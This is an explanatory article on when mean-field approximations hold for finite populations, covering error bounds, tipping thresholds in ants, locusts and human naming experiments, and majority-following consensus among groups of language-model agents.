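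Real groups, such as the maple syrup cartel, may notice a single defector even when they are large. A mean-field model would wrongly predict that cooperation fails in such groups, because it leaves out the monitoring that supports cooperation.

The equilibria of finite games do not always approach the mean-field equilibrium as the population grows. Cardaliaguet and Rainer's *An example of multiple mean field limits in ergodic differential games* (2019) gives a counterexample for games that go on forever and in which players care about their long-run average cost. For any cost from the planner's optimum up to a level at least as high as the mean-field equilibrium cost, some sequence of equilibria approaches that cost as the number of players grows. This holds even if players see only one another's positions, not their actions. Cardaliaguet and Rainer contrast this with earlier results showing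 that finite equilibria do converge in games of limited length.

The approximation also ignores coalitions, because its equilibrium condition only rules out gains from one agent changing its choice alone. Suppose a single company directs 80% of the drivers in the road example and wants to minimise their average journey. It would send about 37% of all drivers down A and 43% down B. The other 20% would all choose A, which would take 21.3 minutes, compared with 24.3 for B. The company's drivers would average just under 23 minutes, compared with 23.3 in the mean-field equilibrium, where no driver could shorten their journey by switching roads alone.

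The problem is harder with two rival companies, because each has to consider how the other would respond to a change in its traffic. Bensoussan, Huang and Laurière (2018), in *Mean Field Control and Mean Field Game Models with Several Populations*, found that the usual pair of equations, one for a typical agent's prospects and one for how the population moves, can't describe this kind of equilibrium. Describing it requires "master equations", which cover every distribution the two populations might reach, not only the path they follow.

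Some extensions keep the average for most of the population and treat the exceptions separately. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (2025) describes models with several populations, models with one influential agent or a leader, and models with a mixture of cooperative and selfish agents.

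## How large must a population be for the mean-field approximation to hold?

The population size needed for the mean-field approximation to be accurate varies widely. The approximation can predict a long-run average well with a hundred agents, yet be inaccurate for a ten-step game with a million. Much depends on whether small chance deviations from the crowd's predicted behavior fade, add up or grow.

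### Chance errors of 1/√N

A mean-field model leaves out the chance variation in a real crowd. When N agents independently choose between two equally likely options, like the commuters who tossed coins, the share choosing either option typically differs from one half by 1/(2√N). Each agent adds 1/4 to the variance of the number choosing that option, so the number has a standard deviation of √N/2, and dividing by N gives the error in the share. The error is 5 percentage points for 100 agents and 0.5 for 10,000, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many agents.

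How much this error matters depends on how strongly payoffs respond to the share. On road A in the two-road example, an error of 5 percentage points changes the journey time by a minute, and an error of 0.5 points changes it by 6 seconds.

### Long-run averages and errors of 1/N

The mean-field prediction can be far more accurate for an average over many days than for any one day. In that example, drivers who each took road A with probability 2/3 had journeys that averaged 6.67/N minutes longer than in an infinite population, which is 40 seconds with ten drivers and 0.4 seconds with a thousand. The errors from days with too many cars on A and days with too few mostly cancel, leaving a remainder proportional to the variance of the share of drivers on A, which falls as 1/N.

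The same can happen in a system that never stops changing. In an example from Gast (2024), informed agents forget at a rate of 1, and uninformed agents learn at a rate of 1 + X, where X is the share already informed. On average, the share therefore changes at a rate of 1 − X − X², which is zero when X is 0.618. With five agents, the long-run average is 0.593, an error of 0.025. With 100 agents, the error is 0.0012, about 20 times smaller.

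The error comes from the X² term. In the long run the average change must be zero, so the averages of X and X² must sum to 1. The average of X² exceeds the square of the average of X by the variance of X, which is about 0.28/N in this example, so X must average slightly less than 0.618. With 100 agents, the share at any one moment is typically about 5 percentage points from 0.618, roughly 40 times the error in the long-run average.

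Gast and Van Houdt (2018), in *A Refined Mean Field Approximation*, proved that errors in long-run averages shrink as 1/N for a broad class of models. The main condition is stability, meaning that the infinite model has one resting point and returns to it exponentially fast from any starting state. In Gast's example, a small deviation shrinks by about 90% in the average time an agent stays informed. Chance keeps adding new deviations, but the old ones decay before they can build up.

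An infinite-population model with two resting points can fail completely as an approximation of long-run behaviour, because it stays forever near whichever point it reaches first. A finite population may eventually move from one to the other, so its long-run average is a mixture of both. Gast and Van Houdt note that no algorithm can decide for every model whether a single resting point attracts all starting states.

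Even when the resting point is stable, the constant in front of 1/N in the error can be large. In one of Gast and Van Houdt's examples, ten servers are busy 90% of the time, and each new customer joins the shorter of two queues picked at random. The average queue in simulations was 2.80 customers, while the mean-field prediction was 2.35, or 16% too low. For another way of sharing out work, the prediction was 29% too low. Gast and Van Houdt derived a correction from the slopes and curvature of the average change at the resting point. It cut these errors to 2% and 0.4%, and takes less than a second to compute for a model with a thousand variables.

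### An upper bound for games with many steps

Agents in a game also plan ahead, so an error in the predicted population distribution can lead them to choose badly. In *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) measure how much reward this can lose them in games of H steps. At each step, an agent's reward is between 0 and 1 and depends on its own situation, its action and how the population is distributed over the possible situations. Yardim et al. give the equilibrium policy of the infinite game to N agents and calculate its exploitability in expected total reward over the H steps.

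They proved an upper bound on exploitability, assuming that small changes in the crowd cause only small changes in rewards and in the chances of moving between situations:

exploitability ≤ C × H² × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) / √N

C depends on the game but not on its length or the number of agents. L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the difference between two crowds that follow the same policy. If L is 1, the sum equals H and the bound is C × H³/√N.

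The sum appears because the crowd at one step determines the crowd at the next. At each step, the existing error is multiplied by up to L, and chance adds a new error of about 1/√N. The table shows how the worst-case error builds up with 2,500 agents, where chance adds about 1 percentage point per step.

| L | At the start | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 point | 2 | 2 | 2 |
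| 1 | 1 point | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 1.2 | 1 point | 10 | 32 | over 100, so no guarantee |

When L is below 1, earlier errors shrink over time, as they do in Gast's example. When L is above 1, each extra step multiplies the number of agents needed for the same guarantee by roughly L². Even at L = 1, doubling the length of a game requires 64 times as many agents for the same guarantee, because of the H³ in the bound.

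The rate of 1/√N also relies on a fixed, finite list of situations. For agents whose situations vary continuously, Yardim and colleagues cite an earlier bound that shrinks only as N^(−1/(d + 4)), where d is the number of quantities that describe an agent. Halving that bound takes 32 times as many agents when d is 1 and 1,024 times as many when d is 6.

### A game that defeats a million agents

An upper bound might be too pessimistic, so Yardim and colleagues also built a game in which errors do grow exponentially. Each agent starts on the left or the right with equal probability. Each round has two steps: agents choose A or B, then each moves to a side at random, whatever it chose. The chance of going left is 50% plus eight times the amount by which the left's share exceeds 50%, up to a maximum of 100%. If 51% of agents are on the left, for example, each agent has a 58% chance of going left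 next.

In an infinite population, exactly half the agents are always on each side. A finite population starts with a slightly uneven split, and the imbalance grows about eightfold each round. The table shows a typical run.

| Agents | Share on the larger side at the start | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 6 steps | After 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
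| 10,000 | 50.5% | 54% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.05% | 50.4% | 53.2% | 75.6% | 100% |

Multiplying the population by 64 delays the collapse by only two steps, and even a trillion agents would all be on one side after about 14 steps.

Apart from some small extra terms, the reward for choosing A is the share of agents on the chooser's own side divided by the share on the larger side. The reward for B is the share on the opposite side divided by the same number. When the split is even, both rewards are 1. The extra terms favour whichever action is less common, so the only mean-field equilibrium is to choose A and B equally often. But once everyone is on one side, the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. In a typical 20-step game with a million agents, an agent following the mean-field policy would receive about 6.6 of a possible 10, and one that always chose A would receive about 9.8.

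Yardim and colleagues used this game to prove that exploitability can grow in proportion to H unless the population is at least proportional to 2^H. The theorem gives only the rate of growth, so 2^H is not itself a threshold. For 20 steps, 2^H is about a million, but keeping the split in this game within 5 points of even throughout would take about 2 × 10^18 agents. With 2^H agents, the constants in the proof guarantee a gain from deviating only in games of more than about 2,200 steps.

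Yardim and colleagues point out that the finite game has a simple policy, the same at every step. In a long game, agents could gain very little per step by deviating from it. The mean-field solution differs from this policy because it depends on a balance that no real population can keep.

The example works only if the crowd strongly affects where agents end up. If the crowd affects only rewards, as when traffic slows drivers down but doesn't change which road they take, L is at most 1 and errors can't grow in this way.

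Yardim and colleagues found a similar contrast in games that never end, where each reward counts for γ times as much as the one before. If the crowd never magnifies differences, exploitability is at most a constant divided by (1 − γ)³√N, so quadrupling the number of agents halves the bound. They also constructed games that violate this condition, in which exploitability falls no faster than N^(−log₂(1/γ)). In those games, halving exploitability takes at least 96 times as many agents when γ is 0.9, and about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many when γ is 0.99.

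### The infinite game can be hard to solve

A mean-field game is useful only if someone can find its equilibrium. Yardim and colleagues proved that in the worst case this is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary N-player game with arbitrary payoffs, because both problems are PPAD-complete. Such problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of them.

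One of the proofs turns any two-player game into a mean-field game by splitting an infinite population in half and assigning each half the role of one player. In the first step every agent picks a strategy, and in the second it receives that strategy's average payoff against the other half. An equilibrium of the mean-field game gives an equilibrium of the original game. Finding an equilibrium can therefore be hard even when a game has only two steps and the population has no effect on how agents move. In games that never end, it can be just as hard to work out where the population will settle under a single fixed policy.

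The difficulty comes from the number of situations and actions, so adding agents doesn't make it worse. Yardim and colleagues note that efficient algorithms exist when crowding only deters agents and doesn't affect how they move, and that these conditions also make the equilibrium unique.

### When agents are not alike

If half of an agent's neighbours always attack and the other half always retreat, a single average treats every neighbour as attacking half the time, which is true of none of them. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues, 2020) sorts agents into types and gives each type its own average. It proves that the error is at most proportional to the average distance between an agent's action and the average action for its type, and that this bound falls as the number of types rises. With one type per agent, the description is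 exact but no simpler than tracking every agent separately.

The method was tested in simulated battles between four teams of 72 agents. The team that tracked a separate average for each type won 60% of 1,000 games against opponents that used one overall average or none. Each method's team had slightly different rewards, which may explain part of the difference. When the types are unknown, the algorithm groups agents by their recent actions.

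A model that has to predict each type's average, instead of observing it, needs many agents of every type. If 100 agents are split equally among ten types, each type has ten members. When those members choose independently between two equally likely options, the share choosing either one has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

Ying (2026), in *Steady-State Approximation Error of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models*, studied populations of N agents in which no two are the same, and proved that the squared distance between the population's state and the infinite model's equilibrium averages at most a constant divided by N. The typical distance is therefore at most of order 1/√N, as with identical agents. This bound requires only stability when agents are identical, but when they differ it also requires robustness, which means that a change in one agent's state must have a total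 later effect on the population of order 1/N.

Ying's example is an epidemic in which people's chance of catching the infection from a contact is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If infections from outside arrive at a tenth of the rate at which people recover, the equations give 14.7% infected in the long run. Using a single type of person with the average susceptibility would give almost the same result, 14.8%.

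*Second-Order Steady-State Approximation of Heterogeneous Mean-Field Models* (Ying, 2026) extends the 1/N result for long-run averages to agents that differ from one another. The result requires a stable resting point and a stronger form of robustness. Under further conditions, a correction like Gast and Van Houdt's leaves an error that shrinks faster than 1/N.

Most guarantees about exploitability concern the average gain from deviating. When agents differ, this average can be small even if a few agents could gain a lot. For example, if 100 drivers out of 10,000 could each save 50 minutes by switching and the others could save nothing, the average gain would be only 30 seconds.

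Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, proved that the gain from changing strategy alone can be small for every agent at once if moving one agent, however far, has only a limited effect on the others. Under a weaker condition that lets the effect grow with the distance moved, as when one person's fortune raises average wealth, the guarantee leaves out agents with extreme starting positions, but it covers a wider range of positions as the population grows. The older guarantees were already enough for cases where agents' situations can vary only within fixed limits.

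### Large agents, networks and shared shocks

Suppose a haulage company has 20% of the traffic and tosses one coin to choose between roads A and B for its whole fleet, while every other driver tosses a separate coin. Even with very many other drivers, road A's share of the traffic will be close to either 40% or 60%. In general, if agents have shares w₁, w₂ and so on of the total, the result varies as much as it would with 1/(w₁² + w₂² + …) agents of equal size, which is about 25 here.

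Major–minor models keep the large agent out of the average. Each small agent responds to the mean field and to the large agent's actions, while the large agent plans for how the small agents will collectively react. The model predicts a mean field for each course the large agent might take. The accuracy of the approximation then depends on the number of small agents.

On a network, the number of neighbours may matter more than the size of the population. For an agent with six neighbours, the local share typically varies by 20 points, whether the network has a thousand members or a million. Graphon games describe dense networks, in which an agent's number of links grows with the population. A graphon is a function that gives the strength of the connection between any two positions in the network, so each agent responds to its own weighted average.

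Banks are a standard example of agents that interact with only part of the population, because they lend to some banks and not to others. *Heterogeneous Mean Field Games and Local Well-posedness* (Qiao, 2025) combines several kinds of graphon game into one framework and proves that a unique equilibrium exists over a short enough period. The strategies in that equilibrium are approximately an equilibrium for N players if the finite system is close to the infinite one. Sparse networks, in which agents have only a few links each, don't have a useful graphon as their limit and need other methods.

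Agents may also respond to how crowded their immediate surroundings are. Djete (2026), in *Non-exchangeable mean field games with moderate interactions and common noise*, allows this surrounding area to shrink as the population grows, provided that the number of agents inside it still grows without limit. If a million people are spread evenly over a city and each responds to crowding within one ten-thousandth of its area, each responds to only about 100 people.

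Djete's model also includes a graphon, which describes how agents are connected, and a shock that affects all of them. It requires rewards and movements to change continuously with the crowd, and every agent to have some random movement of its own. Under these conditions, approximate equilibria of the finite games approach mean-field equilibria as the population grows, and every mean-field equilibrium is the limit of some sequence of approximate equilibria of finite games. The theorems describe the limit and don't give the population size at which the approximation becomes good.

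Shared shocks correlate agents' choices, and even a weak correlation limits the accuracy of the mean-field approximation. At a correlation of ρ = 0.01, the effective number of agents can't exceed 1/ρ, or 100, so the share choosing one of two equally likely options has a standard deviation of at least 5 percentage points, even with a million agents. Ying gives the extreme case, in which all agents do the same thing. A model could perfectly predict each agent's chance of acting and still be wrong about the crowd every time, because the share that acts is always 0% or 100%.

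The remedy is to calculate a separate mean field for each course the shock might take. Drivers would use one prediction for snow and another for a dry day, and the approximation would hold on each day if the remaining differences between drivers were independent. Calculating these predictions is harder because agents have to plan for every possible course.

### A checklist for a real system

The checks below are rough, but they don't require a proof, and most of them need only a simple simulation.

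1. Decide whether the aim is to predict one run or a long-run average, and how large an error is acceptable. For an even choice, a typical error of t in the share on a single run takes 1/(4t²) independent agents, which is 100 for 5 points and 2,500 for 1 point. A long-run average may need far fewer if the system is stable.

2. Work out how many agents really count. Use the number of neighbours if agents respond only to them, 1/(w₁² + w₂² + …) if some agents are much larger than others, and at most 1/ρ if choices are correlated. If several of these apply, start with the smallest.

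3. Move the starting share in the model by one point and see what happens to the gap. If the gap shrinks, chance errors should fade as well. If it grows by a factor g at each step, a game of H steps needs at least g^(2H) times as many agents as a single step. For 20 steps, that is 45 times as many when g is 1.1 and about 1,500 times as many when g is 1.2.

4. Start the model from several different crowds, including very lopsided ones. If it settles in different places, the mean field can't show on its own which one the real population will reach.

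5. Look for anyone who responds to a particular agent. Examples are a cartel that punishes a single member, a crowd that follows one expert, or a company that directs many drivers at once. These need a model in which those agents appear separately.

6. Simulate the finite system at the real population size, or at two smaller sizes if that is too expensive. With four times as many agents, errors in single runs should halve and errors in long-run averages should fall to a quarter. If they don't, return to the earlier checks.

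7. Fix everyone else's policy in the simulation and let one agent search for a better one. The gain it finds is a minimum estimate of the exploitability, because a better search might find more. Repeat this for unusual agents as well as typical ones.

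## Why do some populations change behaviour abruptly as they grow?

When agents copy one another, a small change in conditions can turn an evenly divided crowd into a nearly unanimous one. The simplest account of this is the Curie–Weiss model, a mean-field model of a magnet in which each atom points up or down. Physicists write the two directions as +1 and −1, and models of opinion often write yes and no the same way (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026, *Opinion dynamics*), so the same equations can describe people choosing between two options.

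### The Curie–Weiss model

Let m be the average opinion, which is 0 when the population splits evenly and 1 when everyone says yes. An average of 0.5 means that 75% say yes. Each agent reconsiders from time to time, and the odds that it then says yes rather than no are e^(2βm) to 1. The majority force, β, sets how strongly agents follow the average. Researchers have measured it in language-model agents.

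Suppose 55% of the population say yes, so m is 0.1. Agents with a β of 0.5 then say yes 52.5% of the time, which halves the lead of yes over no. With a β of 1 they say yes 55% of the time, so the lead hardly changes. With a β of 2 they say yes 60% of the time, which doubles it.

In general, an agent's average opinion after reconsidering is tanh(βm). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that nearly equals its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 and −1. The population settles when this response matches the average that produced it, which is the consistency condition of a mean-field model:

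m = tanh(βm)

An even split always satisfies this equation. If β is at most 1, it is the only solution, and any lead dies away. If β is above 1, a small lead grows until the curve levels off, and the population ends up with a majority for yes or an equally large one for no.

| Majority force β | Average opinion m | Split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 50–50 |
| 1.01 | 0.17 | 59–41 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 75–25 |
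| 1.5 | 0.86 | 93–7 |

The equation doesn't include N, the number of agents. With a β of 0.9, a thousand agents and a million agents both stay divided, so growth causes an abrupt change in this model only if it also raises β.

A population can change behaviour abruptly as it grows if its members' influences add up instead of averaging out. Suppose each agent responds to the number of agents by which one option leads, and every member of the population adds 0.02 to β. β then reaches its threshold of 1 at 50 agents. A population of 40 has a β of 0.8 and stays evenly divided, one of 55 splits about 75–25, and one of 75 splits about 93–7. If agents instead respond to percentages, or to a fixed number of neighbours, growth does not change β.

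### Real transitions and finite-size effects

These splits are exact only for an infinite population, and in a finite one they fluctuate by chance. At a β of 0.9, 100 agents typically split about 63–37 at any given moment, because they amplify one another's random deviations, while 10,000 agents typically split about 52–48. An observer of only the 100 agents could mistake this finite-size effect for a real majority.

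Above the threshold, a small group's majority keeps dissolving and often re-forms on the other side. At a β of 1.1, a group of 100 is only about twice as likely to be at a 75–25 split as at an even one. With 10,000 agents, the 75–25 split is about 10²⁹ times as likely as the even one, so the majority is effectively permanent. This is why millions of drivers won't change sides of the road by accident, although three drivers on an island might.

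To tell a real transition from a finite-size effect, researchers repeat the measurement at several population sizes N. Below a real threshold, the typical lead shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, while above it the lead levels off at a fixed value. As N grows, the curve between the two gets steeper and the steep part narrows around one point. If the change is gradual, the curve keeps roughly the same slope at every population size.

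Simulating a small population can also give the wrong threshold. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) simulated a minority trying to replace a convention and found that, with too few agents, the minority appeared to need fewer members than it really did. With 10,000 agents and 1,000 time steps, the error fell to about 0.1 percentage points.

Two other signs can be checked without changing N. The results of many runs under the same conditions should form two separate clusters, with few in between. The outcome may also depend on the starting point, which physicists call hysteresis. For example, two identical pieces of iron under the same conditions can differ in magnetisation because only one was magnetised earlier.

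### Ant trails

Pharaoh's ants mark the way to food with a pheromone, a chemical that other ants follow and renew but that soon evaporates. *Phase transition between ordered and disordered foraging in Pharaoh's ants* (Beekman, Sumpter and Ratnieks, 2001) showed that small colonies forage in a disorganised way and larger ones along trails. In the experiment, as described in *Phase Transitions in Insect Populations* (Myers, 2006), the researchers placed a feeder of sugar solution 50 centimetres from the nest and counted the ants at it at fixed intervals. In colonies of fewer than 600 ants, the number at the feeder didn't rise. In larger colonies it usually did, although some trials still produced no trail.

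In their model, each ant on the trail attracts each ant off it at a fixed rate, whatever the colony's size, so an ant in a colony of 700 has more than twice as many possible followers as one in a colony of 300. Recruitment per ant on the trail therefore grows with the colony, just as β rises by 0.02 with each agent. Ants are also less likely to lose a well-used trail.

In *How many more is different?* (2025), Calvert, Richa and Randall simplify this model and find that trails become possible at about 2√(s/r) − q/r ants. Here r is the rate at which one ant on the trail attracts each ant off it, q is the rate at which each ant finds the food alone, and s is the rate at which the trail loses ants. With their illustrative values (s = 2, r = 0.002, q = 0.03), the critical size is about 48. If r were four times as large, it would be about 28. The critical size therefore depends on how strongly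 the ants interact, so a figure such as 600 or 700 applies only to one species in one arena.

Beekman and colleagues also tested for hysteresis. They put the feeder beside the nest until 20 to 40 ants were feeding, then moved it back to 50 centimetres. Colonies of 300 gained nothing from this head start. In colonies of 700, the number of ants at the feeder rose by 4.6 on average with the head start and by 2.6 without it. The model predicts a difference of this kind, but both averages had a spread of 3.3, so the evidence is only suggestive.

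The arena stayed the same size, so larger colonies were also denser, and the experiment can't separate the effects of size and density. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes a colony with two food sources, where ants choose between them at random at first, form one trail as the flow of ants increases, then form two as the food sources become crowded.

### Marching locusts

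Physicists had predicted that animals moving in groups would switch rapidly from disordered movement to a common direction as they became more crowded. Buhl, Sumpter and colleagues (2006) tested this in *From disorder to order in marching locusts* by putting desert locusts in a ring-shaped arena and tracking their direction with software. When seven or fewer were moving, they rarely lined up for long. With 10 to 25, they marched together for long periods but sometimes all reversed. With 30 or more, about 74 per square metre, they kept to one direction until the trial ended.

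The reversals at middling densities resemble the changes of majority in the group of 100 agents just above the threshold. In the model that Buhl and colleagues used, each locust adjusts its movement towards the average of its neighbours' movements, with some random error. A locust in a sparse group often has no neighbours near enough to follow, while one in a dense group follows the steadier average of many. Later experiments found that locusts don't explicitly align with their neighbours, so the model's mechanism is probably wrong even though it predicted the pattern.

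Number and density rose together here too. If locusts respond only to those nearby, doubling both their number and the size of the ring would leave each with the same number of neighbours, so the larger group would be no more likely to line up.

### Thresholds in number alone

Some models have a threshold in population size itself. Ant colonies with two identical routes to food sometimes crowd onto one route, then later onto the other. In a model by Föllmer and Kirman that Calvert and colleagues analyse, each ant changes route on its own at rate s and meets other ants at rate r, taking the route of the ant it meets. The critical colony size is r/s + 1, which is 51 ants when r = 1 and s = 0.02.

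When all the ants are on one route, the rate at which a first ant strays grows with the size of the colony, but a lone stray returns at a rate of 1.02 per unit of time whatever the size. In a colony of 20, the first ant strays at a rate of 0.4. In the long run, the colony must go from no strays to one as often as it goes back, so it spends about 2.5 times as long with no strays as with one. In a colony of 200, the first ant strays at a rate of 4, so the colony spends about four times as long with one stray as with none. The two rates are equal at 51 ants. Small colonies therefore tend to agree and large ones to divide, although individual ants behave the same way in both. An equation for the average does not show this change. It predicts an even split at every size, because copying in one direction cancels copying in the other.

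Calvert and colleagues call 51 ants a critical number because the most common state changes there from all ants on one route to an even split. Typical behaviour changes much more slowly. The share of ants on one route typically differs from one half by 36 percentage points with 26 ants, 29 points with 51 and 23 points with 101. A population size can be critical by this definition without an observer seeing any jump in behaviour.

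Two older models of the same behaviour predict the reverse, that small colonies use both routes and large ones alternate between them. Calvert and colleagues know of no experiment that has shown which prediction is correct. Experiments on fish provide more direct evidence, as schools became less aligned as they grew, although the fish kept a similar local density and interacted in similar ways.

Predictions based on averages can also fail near these thresholds. In a model of insects taking up a task, with a critical size of 47, the average-based prediction was accurate for small groups and very large ones but badly wrong just above 47. Testing it only with 10 agents and 1,000 would not have revealed the error.

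### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

A convention can change because a few people refuse to follow it. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members were paired at random and each typed a name for a face in a picture. They gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Members saw only their own and their partners' choices, but every group soon agreed on a name.

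The researchers then had a committed minority of confederates in each group always use the same new name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other participants were using it. The largest minority to fail was 21% and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair of groups, adding a single confederate turned failure into success.

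This threshold is a share of the population, so six confederates are enough in a group of 24, but a group of 1,000 would need about 240. A campaign of fixed size therefore becomes less likely to overturn the convention as the population grows, while one that grows in proportion keeps about the same chance.

The Curie–Weiss model shows why the share of committed agents should matter and why the share needed to change a population's behaviour needn't be a quarter. Suppose nearly everyone says no, but some agents always say yes and the rest tend to follow the average, more strongly when β is higher. The majority for no collapses once the committed share reaches 1.4% if β is 1.1, 9% if β is 1.5 and 24% if β is 3. If the other agents always join the larger side, the share needed is 50%. None of these figures depends on the population size, N.

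Memory has a similar effect in the model that Centola and colleagues used, where people choose the name they have seen most often in recent rounds. In their supplementary materials, the threshold is 24.2% if people remember 12 rounds, a little over 10% if they remember four, and about 40% if they remember 100. Someone who remembers only four rounds can easily have met confederates in most of them. The threshold also falls below 10% if people like the new name twice as much as the old one.

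Later estimates of the threshold vary about as widely as these models suggest. *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) reviewed models and data on norms that spread from a minority to a majority. The average threshold was 24% in models and 27% in empirical data, but thresholds ranged from 10% to 43%, and some populations never tipped. *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* cites evidence of a threshold as low as 0.3% for changes in English and Spanish usage. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found thresholds from 2% to 67% among language-model agents, depending on the model and how strongly it favoured one name.

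Population size can influence which convention wins. *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations* (Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola, 2021) describes an experiment in which groups of 2 to 50 people invented labels for unfamiliar shapes. Separate pairs shared 6% of their labels, while separate groups of 24 shared 35% and separate groups of 50 shared 50%.

The proposed explanation is a share threshold. Suppose a label spreads once a quarter of the members have thought of it independently. A common label that 35% of people would think of reaches this threshold in 58% of pairs and about 93% of groups of 50. A rare label that 5% would think of reaches it in about 10% of pairs, but in fewer than one in a million groups of 50. Almost any label can therefore win by luck in a pair, whereas large groups nearly always settle on common ones, such as "crab". But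 when 37% of a group of 24 were confederates promoting a rare label, "sumo", it won in all six trials.

The four kinds of threshold respond differently to growth.

| Threshold in | Example | What happens if the population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of influence | β = 1 in the Curie–Weiss model | Nothing, unless agents also influence one another more strongly |
| Density | Marching locusts | Nothing if the space doubles too |
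| Share | Names for a face | Nothing if the committed minority doubles too |
| Number | Ants with two identical routes | The population can cross the threshold with nothing else changed |

### Smooth curves and few data points

A few results can suggest a sharp threshold even when the change is gradual. Centola and colleagues tested ten groups, none with a minority between 21% and 25%, so a steep but smooth curve would fit their data about as well as a jump. Everall and colleagues define the threshold as the share of adopters when adoption accelerates fastest, but every S-shaped curve has such a moment, even a gradual one. Their average threshold of about 25% also includes only cases where a majority eventually switched.

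The clustering of results is better evidence of two stable states than the location of any one threshold. In the review, most populations ended with either very few adopters or almost only adopters. The ten naming groups show the same gap, with 6% on one side and at least 72% on the other. The head start given to ant colonies of 700 is weaker evidence of the same kind.

Evidence that a transition sharpens with size comes mainly from simulations. In the naming model, the range of minority sizes that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail narrows as the population grows from 20 to 1,000. The threshold then stays at 24.2% up to 100,000 agents. This is how a real transition should behave, but it shows only that the model has one. The human groups all had 20 to 30 members, too narrow a range to show whether a transition sharpens with size in people.

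A short study can also make a threshold harder to locate, because it may record a failure where a longer one would record a success. In the same simulations, 45 rounds, the average length of the experiment, were not always enough for minorities of 25% to 30% to win over everyone. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* simulated 1,000 agents and found no spread within 50,000 steps when the committed minority was below 19%, and rapid spread when it was above 25%. Between those figures, the delay depended heavily on how many agents were willing to explore.

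A sharp threshold in a naming game may not carry over to other conventions. Özden (2024), in *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, objects that people have little attachment to the name of a stranger's face, and that the naming experiment paid them to agree. People are more attached to habits such as eating meat and driving, and the alternatives often cost more. Özden cites a study of people choosing between reusable mugs and disposable cups, where the tipping point was between 50% and 65%.

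## How does group size change the behaviour of language-model agents?

The Curie–Weiss model also describes groups of language-model agents fairly well. To measure an agent's majority force, β, researchers show it many different groups and record how often it joins the larger side. With some language models, β falls as the group gets bigger, so a group can lose its agreement just by growing. In experiments with a different design, larger groups have more certain outcomes.

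### Agents that see everyone's choice

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) had groups of agents choose between two meaningless options, the letters k and z. Half of each group started with each letter. At every step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the letter each one supported, and replied with the letter it wanted to support. Agents had no memory and could not see their own last choice, and nothing in the prompt asked them to agree. Most models slightly prefer one letter, so the researchers swapped the labels at random to cancel that bias.

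The experiments covered ten models released in 2023 and 2024, with an average of ten updates per agent. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but didn't reach unanimity before the runs ended.

For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent supports an option followed the Curie–Weiss curve:

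P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

As before, m is the average opinion, so it is 0.2 when 60% of the list supports k. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against a narrow majority.

De Marzo and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- If β is below 1, the group stays close to an even split.
- If β is between 1 and about (ln N)/2, one letter keeps a majority, but some agents always dissent.
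- If β is above (ln N)/2, the group quickly becomes unanimous.

The upper threshold depends on N because a single dissenter breaks unanimity. When nearly everyone agrees, each agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters is N × e^(−2β), which falls to one when β equals (ln N)/2. At β = 2, about 2% of agents dissent at any moment, or about one agent in a group of 50 and 20 in a group of 1,000. In the Curie–Weiss model, the group of 50 is unanimous about a third of the time, and the group of 1,000 only a few billionths of the time.

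Most models also had a lower β in larger groups. The critical size is where the falling β meets the rising threshold. Beyond it, the time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with N.

| Model | Release | Critical size | β at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | above 1,000 | above 3.5 |

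A group can fall short of unanimity even when nearly all its agents agree. At a β of 1.7, about 96% of agents agree, so a group of 30 Llama agents at its limit typically has one dissenter. Agreement weakens further as the group grows. When 150 Llama agents failed to agree, the researchers split them by opinion and ran each part again, repeating this until the parts were small enough to agree. A part with 25 members agreed quickly. The evidence for the largest groups is limited, since the coordination times for GPT-4 Turbo come from three runs with 500 agents and one run with 1,000.

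### The comparison with Dunbar's number

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia published the final version in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. "Human scale" refers to Dunbar's number, the number of people with whom someone can keep up social relationships without formal rules. The University of Konstanz's announcement on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, gives it as 150 to 200. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primates with a relatively larger neocortex, a part of the brain, live in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They plotted humans on the same chart at 200, close to the trend line.

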